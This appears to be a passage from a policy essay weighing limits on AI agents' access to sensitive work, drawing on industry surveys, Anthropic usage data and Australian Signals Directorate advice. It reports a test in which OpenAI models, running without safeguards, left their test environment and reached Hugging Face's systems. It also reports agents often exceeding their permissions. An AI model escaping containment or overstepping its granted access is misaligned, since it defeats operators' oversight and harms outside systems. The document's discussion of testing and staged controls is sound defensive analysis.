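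Among large organisations, which McKinsey defines as those with yearly revenue over $1 billion, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller ones did not change. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing. Agents in IT may need administrators' rights, and agents in knowledge management may search large numbers of internal documents, so organisations do not seem to be starting cautiously with trivial work. But the survey did not measure what data the agents could open.

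The CSA survey of 228 professionals comes closer to measuring access. Agents worked with internal applications at 56% of organisations, cloud infrastructure at 44% and data platforms at 37%. Most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, but 57% were moderately or highly confident that the agents in their own organisations had appropriate access. Netskope (2026), a vendor's report, found that agents had write access to email at 40% of organisations and to identity providers at 8%. Write access to an identity provider is hard to describe as low-risk, because an agent that can change records there might be able to give people access to other systems.

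Anthropic's data is more reassuring. Most calls were low-risk, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. But the data covers only one company's models, and Claude rated the calls, often when it could not see what customers had built around it. The 0.8% of calls rated irreversible also amount to about 8,000 in the sample. A call that changes nothing can count as reversible and still lead to a permanent loss of privacy. One group of calls in the study retrieved patients' medical records for display.

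The incident figures also need care. Companies that sell protection for agents paid for two of the CSA surveys, and Zenity helped write the questions for the one it funded. Its chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He appears to have counted everyone except the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions, although only 53% said their agents had done so. The rise in incidents from 47% in one survey to 65% in the other may be due to different questions or respondents.

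These sources provide decent evidence that agents commonly have broad access and that many organisations could not enforce a limit today because they do not know which agents they have. In the survey that Zenity paid for, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 31% had formally adopted a policy on using agents. None of the sources shows what share of agents do only low-risk, non-sensitive work.

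A limit on approved agents does not affect an agent that an employee sets up on their own. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 29% of employees share confidential company documents with AI tools, and 16% share logins and passwords. These figures cover chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. A strict limit could make the problem worse if employees who can't get an approved agent for confidential work use a private account instead. The surveys did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason for a company to offer a supervised alternative when it forbids something its staff find useful.

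### The cost of uses forgone

The limit also excludes confidential work, which is often where help would be most valuable. A lawyer would save more time if an agent could search case files than if it could only search published judgments. Even after the gym incident, Bird argues that an agent usually needs generous permissions to be of real use, and that they are still worth granting if people are honest about the risk.

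Nobody appears to have measured how much organisations lose by keeping agents away from sensitive work. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, the unchanged profit figure suggests that most companies would lose little by waiting while controls improve. A company that already has a valuable, well-tested use for agents could lose more.

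The strongest case for going beyond low-risk work is cyber defence. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a test in which OpenAI's models, running without their usual safeguards, left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The agency saw the test as a warning about agents, but also judged that they could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security.

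An agent that defends a network can hardly avoid sensitive data, because it has to read security logs, which show how the network is built and where it is weak. To stop an attack, it may also need the power to disconnect machines. Under a strict limit, defenders would have to do this work without agents while attackers used them freely. In July, the agency instead advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as confidence grows.

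A company could do this in stages. At first, the agent might only sort alerts, working from a copy of the logs with no way to send data outside. Next, it could recommend disconnecting a laptop, and an analyst would decide. Later, it could disconnect a laptop by itself for up to an hour, but never a server. The possible damage at each stage is limited and mostly reversible. But even the first stage breaks a strict rule against sensitive data, so the July advice makes sense only if the May guidance describes a starting point.

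### Evidence that could justify wider use

The guidance links its caution to the immaturity of practices, tests and standards, but the agencies do not specify what would count as mature. A company therefore has to set its own conditions before it expands an agent's work. The following kinds of evidence would be relevant:

- Outside testers have attacked the same kind of agent with the same tools and safeguards, and have adapted their attacks to its defences. The number of attempts matters as well as the result. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the company can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%.
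- Somebody has taken the agent's own credentials and tried to open data and use functions that it does not need. The services refused every attempt.
- Reviewers have caught dangerous requests that the company mixed in with ordinary ones. Without such a test, a high number of approvals could mean either that the agent is safe or that nobody is reading the requests.
- Staff have practised cancelling the agent's access and restoring records it had changed, and know how long both take.
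- The agent has completed a large amount of low-risk work, and the company has looked into the calls that its controls refused.
- The agent does the job better or more cheaply than an ordinary program, by enough to justify the remaining risk.

If a sensitive task is worth $100,000 a year and a compromise would cost $2 million, the task is worth the risk only if the yearly chance of compromise is below 5%. A trial with no known compromise is weak evidence that the chance is that low. Even if agents' risks were independent and the company noticed every compromise, it would need to run about 60 agents for a year without a compromise to be 95% confident that the chance was below 5%. Agents that use the same model are not independent, since an attack wording that works on one may work on all of them, so the company would need more evidence.

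Even good test results may not be enough to justify giving an agent data whose disclosure would cause severe and permanent harm, such as medical records or the names of informants. Practising recovery helps staff restore deleted files from a backup, but it does not help once a stranger has read a diagnosis. An organisation that still wants to use an agent for such work should first make sure that the agent cannot send the data anywhere, whatever the model does.

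Approval also has to expire when the system changes, because a new model, another tool or a wider permission can make earlier tests irrelevant. The agencies recommend keeping a known good version to return to and reducing an agent's access after failures. This is easier if the company has kept the old way of doing the job. Otherwise, it may have to choose between using an agent it no longer trusts and leaving the work undone.
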